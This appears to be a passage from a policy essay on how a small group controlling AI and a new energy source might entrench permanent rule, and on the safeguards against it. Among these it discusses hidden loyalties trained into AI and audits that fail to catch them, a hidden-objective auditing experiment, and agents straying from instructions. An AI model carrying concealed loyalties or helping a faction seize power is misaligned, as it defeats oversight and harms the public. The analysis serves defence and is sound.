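Several prominent people wanted the United States to use or threaten force before the Soviet Union had a bomb. In January 1946 Groves wrote that a truly realistic America would destroy the atomic plants of any country that was not a firm ally. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured attacking the Soviet Union.

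President Truman rejected preventive war, and he kept the bombs in the custody of a civilian commission so that generals could not use them on their own authority. Some officials still advocated such a war after the monopoly ended. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the Navy Secretary, publicly called for a war to compel peace, and the government disowned his speech. A week later the Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson for saying he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites if ordered to.

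Restraint was only part of the explanation, because the bomb might not have won a war against the Soviet Union. In May 1949 a committee of American officers estimated that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill up to 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%. They did not expect the attack to make the Soviet government surrender or to prevent its army from overrunning Western Europe. The United States had sent most of its soldiers home after 1945 and could not have occupied a country that large even if the Soviet army had collapsed.

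The United States had the only atomic bombs but probably not a decisive strategic advantage. A government bent on conquest could have built bombs faster from 1945, though nobody can say whether that would have been enough. Truman's officials also had to consider voters who wanted peace and allies who would have been the first to suffer a Soviet invasion.

The benefits of the monopoly are hard to measure. It probably made Western European governments more willing to ally with the United States, and it may have discouraged a Soviet attack. But Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948, and the United States chose to fly in food and coal instead of forcing its way through.

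The United States kept its lead in numbers much longer than its monopoly. In 1950 it had 299 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union had about five. The Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024) gives a peak of 31,255 American warheads in 1967. The Soviet stockpile did not overtake the American one until the late 1970s. By then the difference mattered little for conquest, because even a much larger arsenal did not make it safe to attack a rival that could destroy a few American cities.

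### Standard Oil and the control of a fuel

John D. Rockefeller and his partners founded Standard Oil in Ohio in 1870, and by about 1880 it refined around 90% of American oil, mainly into kerosene for lamps. The company had one management, and a long court case left detailed evidence of how it worked. OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting states, is a better-known example of control over a fuel, but its members are separate governments that often exceed their agreed production limits, and researchers dispute how much it has ever controlled prices.

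Standard Oil held its monopoly by controlling the route to market, not through a technique that others could not learn. It shipped so much oil that railways gave it secret discounts, and for a time some of them even paid it a fee on its competitors' shipments. It bought many of those competitors, then built or acquired most of the pipelines. Independent refiners could make the same kerosene but had to pay more to move it.

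New oilfields weakened this control. Around 1900 the fields near Baku, then part of the Russian Empire, produced about half of the world's crude oil, so Standard never controlled foreign markets to the same degree. In 1901 drillers struck an enormous gusher at Spindletop in Texas, where strict laws against monopolies helped new companies such as Gulf and Texaco grow. Standard's share of American refining had fallen to roughly 65% by 1911, when the Supreme Court ordered it to be broken up into 34 companies.

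Electric light was also replacing kerosene in cities. It might have ruined the company if motorists had not begun buying large amounts of petrol, which refiners had once treated as waste.

Standard Oil's monopoly made Rockefeller the richest man in America, and he grew richer after the break-up because shares in the separate companies soared. Standard also bought influence over politicians, but never enough to stop the federal government from suing. Kerosene became much cheaper while Standard dominated the industry, partly because its large refineries were efficient. Consumers therefore had less reason to look for a replacement than if Standard had raised prices.

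OPEC's members pushed up oil prices in the 1970s, and by 1980 the price was about ten times its 1973 level. Other countries then drilled in the North Sea and Alaska, power companies switched to coal and nuclear energy, and drivers bought smaller cars. OPEC's share of world oil production fell from about half in 1973 to less than a third in 1985, and the price collapsed in 1986.

### What ended each monopoly?

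| Leader | How long the lead lasted | What ended it | What it gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, in coal and steam | About a century of industrial leadership, though the steam engine reached the Continent in ten years | Emigrating artisans, smuggled and licensed machines, and larger industrial rivals | Wealth, naval power and much of its empire |
| United States, in atomic bombs | Four years as sole owner, then almost 30 with more weapons | A rival state with scientists, uranium and spies | Stronger alliances and perhaps some deterrence |
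| Standard Oil, in refined oil | About 30 years, with a falling share in the last ten | New oilfields, then a court | A vast fortune and some political influence |

People who knew the technology, such as Samuel Slater and Klaus Fuchs, carried much of it out of Britain and Los Alamos. As Kokotajlo argued, a state whose AI did all the research would not have to worry about such people, but a thief who copied the AI could take far more knowledge than one engineer can remember.

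AI could also enforce a ban that British customs officers could not. Gladstone said that inspecting every outgoing parcel would have required an enormous increase in staff. The Earl of Stanhope, who opposed repeal, wanted machine-makers to report all their customers to the government, which he thought would be enough to prevent smuggling. Parliament never tried this, but AI could easily keep such a register and trace the parts of every machine. The British ban also failed because machine-makers wanted foreign orders and could lobby for them. If the officials owned every factory, no independent industry would ask them to change the law.

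A court would not break up their monopoly either, because they would control the courts. If a few of them wanted to attack a rival before it caught up, they would not have to answer to voters. Some might still refuse, as Truman did, but with so few people involved, replacing one or two could change the decision.

AI would not remove rival states. The Soviet Union and the nineteenth-century United States had their own scientists, minerals and large populations, and the leading country could not stop them from building the technology themselves. AI would not eliminate substitutes either, and a high price or a refusal to sell would encourage other countries to look for them. For example, if the officials kept their fusion plants to themselves, other countries would put more effort into solar panels.

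A monopoly of only a few years could matter much more in an AI-run economy. Britain's output grew about 2% a year during its century of leadership, or roughly sevenfold. At the 14-month doubling time from Binder's model, the officials' economy would grow elevenfold in four years, the length of the American monopoly. However, their rivals' economies might be growing nearly as fast.

### A secret that lasted for centuries

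Three cases prove very little about monopolies in general. If 60% of all such monopolies lasted forever, three chosen at random would still all end about 6% of the time (0.4³). These three were also not chosen at random. They are famous and well documented, and two of the three leaders were democracies with strong private businesses, while the third was a company inside one of those democracies.

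The Byzantine Empire kept a weapon called Greek fire secret for much longer. Its sailors sprayed the burning liquid at enemy ships through tubes, and water did not put it out. The Byzantines first used it in the 670s, against Arab fleets attacking Constantinople, and were apparently still using it in the twelfth century. Very few people knew how to make it. In the tenth century the emperor Constantine VII told his son to refuse all foreign requests for it and to say that an angel had forbidden the empire to share it.

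In 812 the Bulgarians captured 36 siphons for spraying Greek fire and a supply of the liquid, but there is no record that they used them. They may not have known how to heat and pressurise the liquid, or how to make more when it ran out. Arab armies had their own burning weapons, though probably none that worked quite the same way. A rival who steals a fusion plant from a small ruling group might have similar trouble if only the group's AI knows how to make its parts, although the rival's own AI would be much better than the Bulgarians at working out how the plant works.

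Sharing the secret with so few people made it easier to lose. When crusaders attacked Constantinople in 1203 and 1204, the defenders do not seem to have used Greek fire, and the knowledge may already have been lost. An AI-run state could avoid such a loss by storing copies of the design. Greek fire had helped the Byzantines save their capital more than once, but it never let them dominate their neighbours. While they still had it, they lost Carthage to the Arabs in 698 and most of Anatolia to the Turks after 1071.

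## What would make the group's control permanent?

Even with a secure monopoly on the new energy source, the dozen officials could lose power in the ways earlier rulers did. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) divides the causes of past collapses into foreign intervention, ageing and death, social or technological change, and revolt.

Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years, and Spanish conquistadors and their local allies brought down the Aztec empire after about a century. Foreigners can also unsettle a government without invading. Japan had almost given up guns, but its government took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Rulers also grow old, and their successors may want something different. New technology can help new ideas spread, as the printing press did with Protestantism. A government's own soldiers may also overthrow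 it, or stand aside while others do.

### How long autocracies last

*Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) counts 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. It defines a regime by the rules that decide which group its leaders come from, so Iran's monarchy and the clerical government that replaced it in 1979 count as two regimes, even though Iran was never a democracy in between.

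The median regime lasted 14 years, but the median for military regimes and those dominated by one person was only eight. About 2% of monarchies fell each year, compared with about 13% of military regimes.

The average dictator lost power after about seven years, but in roughly half of these cases the same group stayed in power under a new leader. When a regime fell, another autocracy followed more than half the time. A country can therefore remain unfree for much longer than any one group rules it.

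If the yearly risk of collapse never changed, a median lifespan of 14 years would mean a risk of about 4.8% a year. At the monarchies' yearly risk of 2%, a regime would have about a 1 in 600 million chance of lasting 1,000 years. It would need a yearly risk of about 0.07%, one-seventieth of 4.8%, to have an even chance of lasting that long.

Rulers have strong personal reasons to avoid losing power. In dictatorships dominated by one person, 69% of leaders who lost office went into exile, were imprisoned or were killed by their opponents.

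### How AI could preserve a government

Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI could remove all four causes of collapse. They assume the AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, but it does not have to be much smarter than people.

Their argument starts with preserving the rulers' goals. A dead ruler's written instructions can't cover situations he never imagined. An AI could instead learn the rulers' judgement by questioning them for years about difficult cases, and engineers could store the whole trained system. If a dispute arose 500 years later, someone could start up the stored copy and ask it, so the rulers' judgement on new questions would, in effect, still be available after their deaths.

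The stored system would have to survive damage to the hardware. The simplest form of error correction is to keep several copies and, wherever they differ, accept the majority version. Suppose each stored bit has a 1% chance of flipping in a year, independently of the others, and computers compare and repair the copies every year. With three copies, the chance that most copies have the wrong value for a given bit is 0.03% a year. With 11 copies, it is about 4 in 10 billion. With 31 copies, the chance that a ten-terabyte file would ever contain a wrong bit in a million years is about 1 in 5,000.

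Real storage is much more reliable than this, and modern error-correcting codes give the same protection with far less duplication. But the calculation holds only if errors are independent, and an earthquake can destroy every drive in a building at once, so the group would have to keep copies on several continents.

The government must also keep pursuing these goals. If it replaced soldiers and officials with AI that reliably pursued the intended goals, its own supporters could no longer desert it. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant government would find such AI easier to build than AI companies do now. It could settle for AI at about human level, spend years studying each system, and ban any AI that was more capable but less trustworthy.

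The AI would still have to learn about a changing world, and learning might alter its goals. The government could regularly reset systems to a state it had already tested, and have fresh copies supervise experienced ones. It could also put each important decision to many copies, giving each copy a different summary of the facts.

Finally, the government has to prevent outsiders from disrupting it. Finnveden and colleagues assume that it already has uncontested military and economic dominance, so no foreign army could defeat it. Its loyal AI systems would far outnumber everyone else and could watch for anyone trying to build weapons of mass destruction, a rival power or an unauthorised settlement in space. New technology would be unlikely to help a powerless faction overtake a government so far ahead, and would stop causing upheavals once people and AI had invented everything important.

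Finnveden and colleagues are most confident that such a government could last for millions of years on Earth, because it could give up economic growth and new technology if necessary. They are more certain that computers could store an AI's goals than that the AI would keep those goals. They claim only that permanent rule is feasible, not that it is likely. Perhaps almost nobody would choose to build an institution they could not later change. In the energy scenario, the officials would first have to achieve the dominance that the last part of this argument assumes.

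### From ten years to a thousand

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a 2008 book chapter, the economist Bryan Caplan asked whether totalitarian regimes were short-lived by nature or by accident. In excerpts that appear in Bet On It's *What the Future Holds*, he observes that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that China began moving towards a market economy after Mao died. He thinks a totalitarian state needs successors who believe in the system, but will fall behind unless it lets them learn from freer countries. What they see there may destroy their belief. Caplan therefore worries most about technology that solves the succession problem, and about a world government that leaves no freer country for comparison.

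According to Econlib (2008), Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more. He said this figure involved guesswork. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* puts the risk of perpetual totalitarianism much lower. The two views are closer than they look, because a regime that lasted a thousand years could still fall.

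Ageing would limit a ruler's time in power far more once he had dealt with coups. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that without ageing, the average dictator would have stayed in power only four years longer. This seems to count against Caplan's emphasis on succession, but the difference is small partly because most dictators lose power some other way before they die of old age. Suppose a ruler has 30 years left to live and a 10% chance of being ousted each year. He can expect about 9.6 years in power, and immortality would raise this only to ten. If AI reduced the yearly risk to 0.1%, he could expect nearly 30 years with ageing and 1,000 without it.

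A ruling group might also be more vulnerable to a death than an average dictatorship. In *Why Dictatorships Fall*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018) find that a dictator's death is especially likely to cause a crisis if he had concentrated great power in his own hands.

The officials could make their control permanent in stages. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which each period of secure rule gives a government time to prepare a longer one. A government might be fairly sure of ten years in power, use them to secure another 20, then 40, and so on.

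If each of these periods carried a 10% risk of collapse, the government would have a 35% chance of surviving ten of them. Because each is twice as long as the last, the ten periods add up to more than 10,000 years. If the risk instead halved with each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the government would have about an 81% chance of never falling. For the risk to keep halving, the government would have to become safer faster than new dangers appear.

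AI could make lasting control harder by speeding up events. If wars and coups came ten times as often, a typical regime would last about 17 months instead of 14 years. Finnveden and colleagues think this would give leaders a reason to seek much greater stability, even if they only wanted to stay in power for life. The faster pace would also leave a new government very little time to achieve that stability.

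### How much energy would permanent rule need?

Storing the goals would take almost no energy. If the AI occupied ten terabytes, 1,000 copies would fit on about 500 large hard drives, which together use roughly four kilowatts, about as much as two electric kettles.

Watching everyone would take far more. Finnveden and colleagues consider having an AI watch each person constantly, though they think much less would probably be enough. They estimate that renting eight A100 chips, which together probably match or exceed the computing power of a human brain, costs about $10 an hour. That comes to about $88,000 a year per person, or $700 trillion for eight billion people, which is seven times current world output. They expect surveillance to become affordable because AGI would make the world much richer and because the price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold in a decade. A 6-fold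 fall would still leave the annual cost above current world output, while a 300-fold fall would reduce it to about $2.3 trillion.

They do not estimate the electricity. A newer chip, the H100, uses about 700 watts and can do roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second, which is at the bottom of their range for the eight older chips. With cooling, an observer might therefore need about 1,000 watts with present hardware. A simpler observer, or one that ran on better chips, might need 100. For eight billion people, the total is:

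8 billion × 100 to 1,000 watts = 0.8 to 8 terawatts

The International Energy Agency's data-centre figures for 2024 imply that the world used an average of about 3.2 terawatts of electricity. Power stations have to generate more, roughly 3.5 terawatts, because they use some of it themselves and power lines lose some. Watching everyone would therefore take between about a quarter and more than double the electricity the world generates.

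| Task | Assumption | Average power |
|---|---|---|
| Store the goals | 1,000 copies of ten terabytes each | 4 kilowatts |
| Watch one large country | 300 million people at 100 to 1,000 watts each | 0.03 to 0.3 terawatts |
| Watch the world | Eight billion people at 100 to 1,000 watts each | 0.8 to 8 terawatts |
| Watch the world selectively | 5 watts for each person, plus 1,000 watts for one in 100 | 0.12 terawatts |
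| Run a robot police force | One robot for every 100 people, at 1,000 watts including its AI | 0.08 terawatts |

If more efficient chips halved the energy needed for each calculation every two and a half years, watching the world would take a sixteenth as much power after a decade, or 0.05 to 0.5 terawatts. A government could save almost as much power right away by using a simple program to screen everyone and a better one to watch the few who seemed dangerous. It could save still more by guarding only weapons laboratories, chip factories and rocket sites.

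But the government might have to watch billions of AI systems in other countries and companies, as well as people. An observer might not understand what a system more capable than itself was doing, which is another reason for the government to ban AI better than its own.

The main expense of the police force's 80 million robots would be making them. At $100,000 each, they would cost $8 trillion, or about 8% of a year's world output, while running them would take little more than 2% of the world's electricity. An army able to defeat other states would need much more money and electricity, because the group would also have to produce aircraft, missiles and ammunition.

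MacAskill describes a government that would need hardly any surveillance. If a ruler could choose the preferences of new AI systems, and eventually of new children, he could create a population that approved of him. This would use little extra energy, but replacing the people already alive would take decades, and the ruler would have to control them until then.

### Would the AI keep the same goals?

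The economist Robin Hanson doubts that an immortal ruler or institution would keep the same values. In his 2022 Overcoming Bias book review, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he points out that firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change. He adds that software doesn't age either, but it "rots", becoming harder to use or maintain.

One reason software rots is that people keep changing the other programs and machines it has to work with. A government that had stopped technological progress could avoid much of this decay. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently cautious government might also forbid philosophical arguments that could change its AI's goals. A government with strong rivals would risk falling behind them if it stopped its own progress, so this answer to Hanson works only for a government that already dominates the world.

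Resetting the AI to an earlier state has a similar drawback, because the AI loses what it has learned since then. Having many copies vote on decisions helps only when they make different mistakes. If each of 101 copies independently had a 10% chance of misjudging a question, the majority would almost never be wrong, but if shared training made them all misjudge the same questions, the majority would still be wrong 10% of the time. Finnveden and colleagues admit that they can't identify and exclude every possible cause of drift. OpenAI's agents strayed from their instructions during single tasks in 2026, and nobody has good evidence about how AI would behave over centuries.

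### What if the officials disagree?

The officials would also have to decide whether their AI should always obey them or enforce a fixed set of goals even against their wishes. If it always obeys them, their government can change whenever they change their minds. Fixed goals may last longer, but the officials would no longer rule.

To show how a ruler might avoid quarrels with his supporters, MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind and filling the government, police and army with copies of himself. Finnveden and colleagues say this might fail because human goals are partly selfish, so each copy would want comfort and status for itself. The copies might distrust one another as much as the original Stalin distrusted his colleagues. An AI designed to have no interests of its own would avoid this problem.

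The dozen officials could instead have an AI enforce an agreement to share power. Finnveden and colleagues think groups that disagree could design AI to carry out a compromise and give it enough force to stop anyone from breaking it. MacAskill thinks countries could make treaties this way if they could inspect each other's military AI. The officials' agreement could also settle the succession by specifying what happens to each official's share of power when he dies. But the officials would have to trust whoever built the AI. If seven of them secretly had it built to favour themselves, the other five might find out only when they tried to use their share of power.

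### Shocks and surviving rivals

The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing human extinction or a collapse without recovery this century. If the risk stayed the same every century, the chance of such a disaster within a million years would be about 63%. Finnveden and colleagues argue that a society run by AI would be much safer, because machines don't catch diseases or need crops. A large asteroid or volcanic eruption threatens people worldwide mainly by filling the air with dust that blocks sunlight for years, which would make crops fail.

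Fusion or fission plants could keep running under the dust, but a government that relied on solar power on Earth would need to store an enormous amount of energy. Supplying one terawatt for three years would take about 26,000 terawatt-hours, nearly as much electricity as the world used in 2024. Binder thinks thin solar panels would help an economy grow fastest, but they would be a poor choice for surviving a dust cloud unless the government also kept other power plants in reserve.

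Finnveden and colleagues are more worried about hacking. Spare copies in a thousand places protect against earthquakes, but one flaw in the software could affect all of them. The government might also face dangers that nobody had thought of, and past stability would not rule them out. A hundred years without a collapse would be good evidence only that the yearly risk was below about 3%. An even chance of lasting a million years would require a yearly risk of about 0.00007%.

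An evolutionary psychologist raises evolution as a slower kind of change in *Could a ‘permanent global totalitarian state’ ever be permanent?*, a question on the Effective Altruism Forum. A population that reproduces also evolves, so people might become better at resisting or undermining their rulers. That might eventually end a government, but evolution usually takes many generations, and a ruler who could choose children's preferences might prevent the change.

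Competition between governments is a more immediate obstacle. Karnofsky, in *Weak point in “most important century”*, calls lock-in one of the less developed parts of his argument. He expects technology to reduce instability from ageing, natural disasters and governments' limited control over their people, but sees less reason to expect it to stop governments attacking one another. War might stop causing change if one country got far ahead, if the major powers agreed to divide up space, or if defence became much easier than attack, but he is far from confident that any of these will happen.

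Hanson criticised Karnofsky's account of lock-in for neglecting this competition. As Karnofsky describes Hanson's view, competition would eventually fill the world with beings who spend nearly all their time working, because those who didn't would lose out. No ruler would have chosen this future, but it might be as hard to escape as a dictatorship. Karnofsky adds that a free society would keep getting chances to choose lock-in, while a society that had chosen it might never be able to reverse the decision.

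Hanson also points out that even a government controlling all of Earth might meet alien competitors in about a billion years. That is a good objection to the word "forever", but it would make no difference to anyone living under the dozen officials.

*Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that writers on lock-in pay too little attention to institutions that have prevented earlier concentrations of power from lasting. Karl Marx correctly saw that industry could concentrate wealth and push wages down, but he did not foresee that democracies would create welfare states. The paper also argues that an early owner of a resource tends to lose control of it, because others invent substitutes and trade moves the resource to whoever can use it best. These forces might stop the officials from gaining so much power, but they would be much weaker once the officials controlled trade and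 the courts.

### Is an energy advantage necessary?

A group could make its rule permanent without a better energy source than its rivals. If defence were much easier than attack, the group could hold one country indefinitely without dominating the others. If watching each person took 100 watts, watching 300 million people would take 30 gigawatts, about 6% of the average electricity use of the United States. Ordinary power stations could supply that.

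An energy advantage would also not be enough to make the group's control permanent. Even with ten times as much electricity as any rival, the officials could still quarrel or be unsure whether their AI would obey them in 50 years.

An energy breakthrough could still help the group greatly in two ways. It might give them the dominance that Finnveden and colleagues assume, but only if it put them so far ahead in production and weapons that rivals could not catch up. It would also let them watch more people without waiting for more efficient chips. If chips became twice as efficient every two and a half years, a group with ten times as much electricity could begin the same surveillance about eight years earlier, and many autocracies have fallen in less than eight years.

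## What could prevent it or break it?

Opponents could try to stop the dozen officials before they get obedient AI, while they are still the only owners of the new energy source, or while their economy is pulling ahead. Most of the available measures stop working at some point in this sequence, and a few would give someone else the kind of unchecked power the measures are meant to prevent.

### Keeping AI from serving a few people

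Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups recommends several protections and argues that they must be in place by the time AI can meaningfully help with a coup.

| Measure | Who must act | Too late when | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules that make AI follow the law and refuse to help with a coup | AI companies, and governments that buy from them | Loyal AI already runs the police or army | The group changes the law or retrains the AI |
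| Audits for hidden loyalties | Companies and outside auditors | The AI that builds new models already has a hidden loyalty | The auditors rely on AI with the same loyalty |
| Sharing the best AI with employees, auditors and legislators | Companies | One group is far ahead and stops sharing | Someone steals or misuses a dangerous capability |
| Buying military AI from several suppliers | Defence ministries | Only one company makes competitive AI | The suppliers all build on the same company's AI |
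| Splitting command of military AI | Legislatures and armed forces | One person commands enough machines for a coup | The ruler replaces commanders who refuse |

Companies can write such rules into a model spec, a document that describes how an AI should behave and that the company trains the AI to follow. A chief executive can quickly rewrite a model spec, while a law is hard to repeal but also hard to pass. Forethought considers contracts between companies and governments a promising compromise because neither side can change them alone.

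But a government can switch suppliers. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department declared the company a supply-chain risk and quickly made an agreement with OpenAI, although OpenAI said its contract contained similar limits.

Audits for hidden loyalties have had some success in experiments. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that had the model's internal parameters and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only question the model, failed. Auditors therefore need far more access than ordinary customers have. The experiment was easier than a real audit because nobody was using advanced AI to hide the aim.

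Companies can make a hidden loyalty harder to insert by dividing up the work. If different teams write the model spec, turn it into training data and train the model, a plotter needs accomplices in several teams. A company can also compute a digital fingerprint of the finished model and store it in several places. Any later tampering would change the fingerprint, but this check can't detect a loyalty inserted during the original training.

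Forethought suggests that armies require several senior people to approve orders to large groups of autonomous weapons. Suppose five officers must approve any use of armed robots at home, and each independently has a 30% chance of approving an unlawful order. All five would approve it only about once in 400 attempts. But if the ruler can replace officers who refuse, he will find five willing ones after trying about 17 on average. The protection therefore depends on who can appoint and remove the officers. More speculatively, Forethought proposes banning autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens, which would leave human soldiers to deal with any uprising.

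80,000 Hours warns that powerful people might remove such protections when they become inconvenient. Forethought accepts this but expects many leaders to be opportunists. A president who never planned a coup might ask an unrestricted AI how to achieve his aims and learn that seizing power would be the best way. Without access to such an AI, he might never try. This argument is weaker for the dozen officials, who set out to keep power and would be willing to spend years removing obstacles.

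### Giving an energy source more than one owner

Rival governments can develop an energy technology together, as they are doing with ITER, the large fusion experiment in France. Its seven members build many of the machine's parts themselves, so engineers in all seven learn how to make them. The members also share the resulting inventions. They gave up nothing they already had, whereas the Baruch Plan of 1946 would have required the United States to give up its atomic bombs.

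Governments would have to start a project like this before any of them was close to success, because a country that expected to succeed alone would have little reason to share. Joint projects are also slow. The United States and the Soviet Union backed the idea behind ITER in 1985, and its main fusion experiments are still more than a decade away. A company might build a cheap fusion plant long before then and keep its manufacturing methods secret.

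Governments can open up a privately owned technology through compulsory licensing, which lets others use a patent without its owner's consent, usually for a fee. The American telephone company AT&T settled a competition case in 1956 by agreeing to license nearly 8,000 existing patents for free. Martin Watzinger and colleagues, in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020), found that other inventors then built on those patents more often, and that young, small companies outside the telephone industry accounted for much of the increase.

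A patent rarely contains everything a manufacturer needs to know. During the First World War, the American government seized German dye patents and licensed them to American companies, but DuPont still had trouble making the dyes and recruited German chemists to help. A secret fusion design would be even harder to copy, because if the officials never patented it, other governments would have no patent to license.

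Competition authorities could block a merger between the leading fusion companies or stop an AI company from buying up all their electricity. They would have to act before the officials controlled the courts, and cases can take years. The American government sued Standard Oil in November 1906 and won in May 1911. An economy that doubled every 14 months, as in Binder's model, would grow more than 14-fold in that time.

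Public ownership would transfer control of the plants from a chief executive to whoever ran the government, so nationalising fusion would help the dozen officials if they were already in office. Local public ownership avoids some of this danger. In Nebraska, public utilities and cooperatives supply all the electricity, and many of them have elected boards. A national government could still take them over, but it would have to overcome many separate organisations.

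### Coalitions and trade

Other countries could bargain with the leader while it still needed their goods. For example, they might sell it chip-making machines only in return for the right to build the new power plants. They would lose this leverage once the leader's factories could make everything it imported. An embargo could prevent new chip factories from opening, but it would affect the leader's existing economy slowly because the machines already bought would keep working.

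Any member of a coalition can profit by breaking its rules. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies agreed not to sell advanced machine tools to the Soviet Union. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway secretly sold the Soviets equipment that could make quieter submarine propellers, and Western governments took years to find out. AI could trace such sales faster, but the coalition's governments would still have to agree to punish one of their own.

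The most important trade restrictions in 2026 protect the country that leads in AI. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the United States tightened its limits on advanced chips for China on 16 November, and the new limits also cover chips that Chinese organisations rent abroad. If a small group took over the American government, it would inherit these controls. China's dominance in solar panels gives it some power to retaliate.

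Countries could also agree on how to divide solar energy in space before anyone can collect much of it. They would have to agree before anyone launches collectors that can build more collectors. A country that was years ahead by then might leave the agreement.

### Threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states deter one another from seeking sole control of superintelligence. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each state would expect its rivals to sabotage its attempt if it came close to dominance, so it would have reason not to try.

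A rival's sabotage could escalate from spying on an AI project and secretly corrupting its training, to openly hacking the data centre's cooling system or nearby power plants, and finally to bombing the site. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states already face this threat, because large AI projects are vulnerable and rivals have strong reasons to attack them. They want governments to make the threat more stable by stating clearly what would provoke an attack and building data centres away from cities.

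Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, so governments might disagree about when a rival had gone too far. A state that feared sabotage could also spread its computers over many sites or bury them, and bombing a data centre does not destroy copies of the AI stored elsewhere. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defended the proposal in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). The title suggests their main reply to the critics, that the alternatives are worse.

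The threat of attack might work better against a new energy source than against AI. Software is easy to copy and hide, but rivals would notice hundreds of new power plants and know what to target. They would have to act before the group had good enough defences, or weapons that could deter them.

An attack delays the group only for as long as it takes to rebuild. If rivals destroy 90% of its plants, the remaining 10% must double about 3.3 times to restore the original number. That takes nearly four years if plants double every 14 months, but less than two months if they double every 16 days, as in Binder's design for a self-copying solar grid. Rivals would have to keep attacking a grid that regrew this quickly, so sabotage would work least well against the fastest-growing energy source.

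An attack can also make the target more determined. In 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that Iraq responded with a larger and more secret effort to build a bomb. In the energy scenario, a foreign attack might also rally the population behind the officials and give them an excuse for emergency rule.

### Can regulators control AI through the electricity grid?

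A large data centre usually needs permission to connect to the grid, so regulators can ask who will use it and for what. Electricity companies already ask some customers such questions. In Quebec, customers that use at least 50 kilowatts for cryptocurrency mining are in a separate category with its own conditions. The European Union requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use every year, but not what their computers do.

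Regulators could go further by requiring an independent audit before a data centre is connected, or a way to shut it down in an emergency. They would have to set these conditions before the data centre opened, because disconnecting it later might also cut off hospitals and banks that relied on its computers. A company could avoid the rules by dividing its work among many small sites or by moving abroad. A 100-megawatt data centre holds about 100,000 advanced chips, at roughly one kilowatt each including cooling, and replacing it would take 200 sites of 500 kilowatts each.

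Data centres with their own generators weaken this kind of control. In 2025 an environmental group used a thermal camera to show that xAI was running 33 gas turbines at its data centre in Memphis before it had an air-pollution permit for any of them. The grid operator could not have shut the site down just by disconnecting it. But the turbines gave off heat that outsiders could see, and they needed a gas pipeline. Ireland's regulator requires new data centres to provide their own generating capacity. This protects the public's electricity supply but could also make the data centres easier to run without the grid.

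A compact fusion plant beside each data centre would also remove the need for a pipeline, so the energy breakthrough could take away this form of control when it was most needed.

Government control of the grid helps against a company plotting a coup, as long as the government is not part of the plot. Once the dozen officials run the government, they also run the grid, and they could use the same emergency switch to cut power to a newspaper or a rival company. Foreign governments could still count the officials' power plants by satellite but could not turn them off.

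### What companies and governments had agreed by late 2026

The main agreements and laws of 2026 mostly concern AI that escapes control or helps outsiders cause harm. They do much less about leaders who misuse AI that obeys them.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September. It is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and have an independent committee of its board review the results. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists the dangers the companies are to watch for, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. Misuse by a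 company's own leaders is not on the list, and the accord has no formal means of enforcement.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of 2026 and to aim for the board committees to meet by the end of January 2027. An independent committee could help restrain a chief executive only if he couldn't choose or dismiss its members, and it would have no power over a president.

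Illinois went further in July, when Governor JB Pritzker signed a law on AI audits that Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly supported (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*). The law requires annual independent audits of how developers of the most advanced models handle safety (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and aims to prevent catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people (CBS News, *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*). A bloodless seizure of power would not meet that test, although an auditor looking for other dangers might find evidence of one.

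The Illinois audits may not survive in their present form. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, that would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in three areas, including outside auditing. One of the bill's two sponsors now wants to let stricter state laws stand. The Trump administration has also tried to override state AI laws without a new statute.

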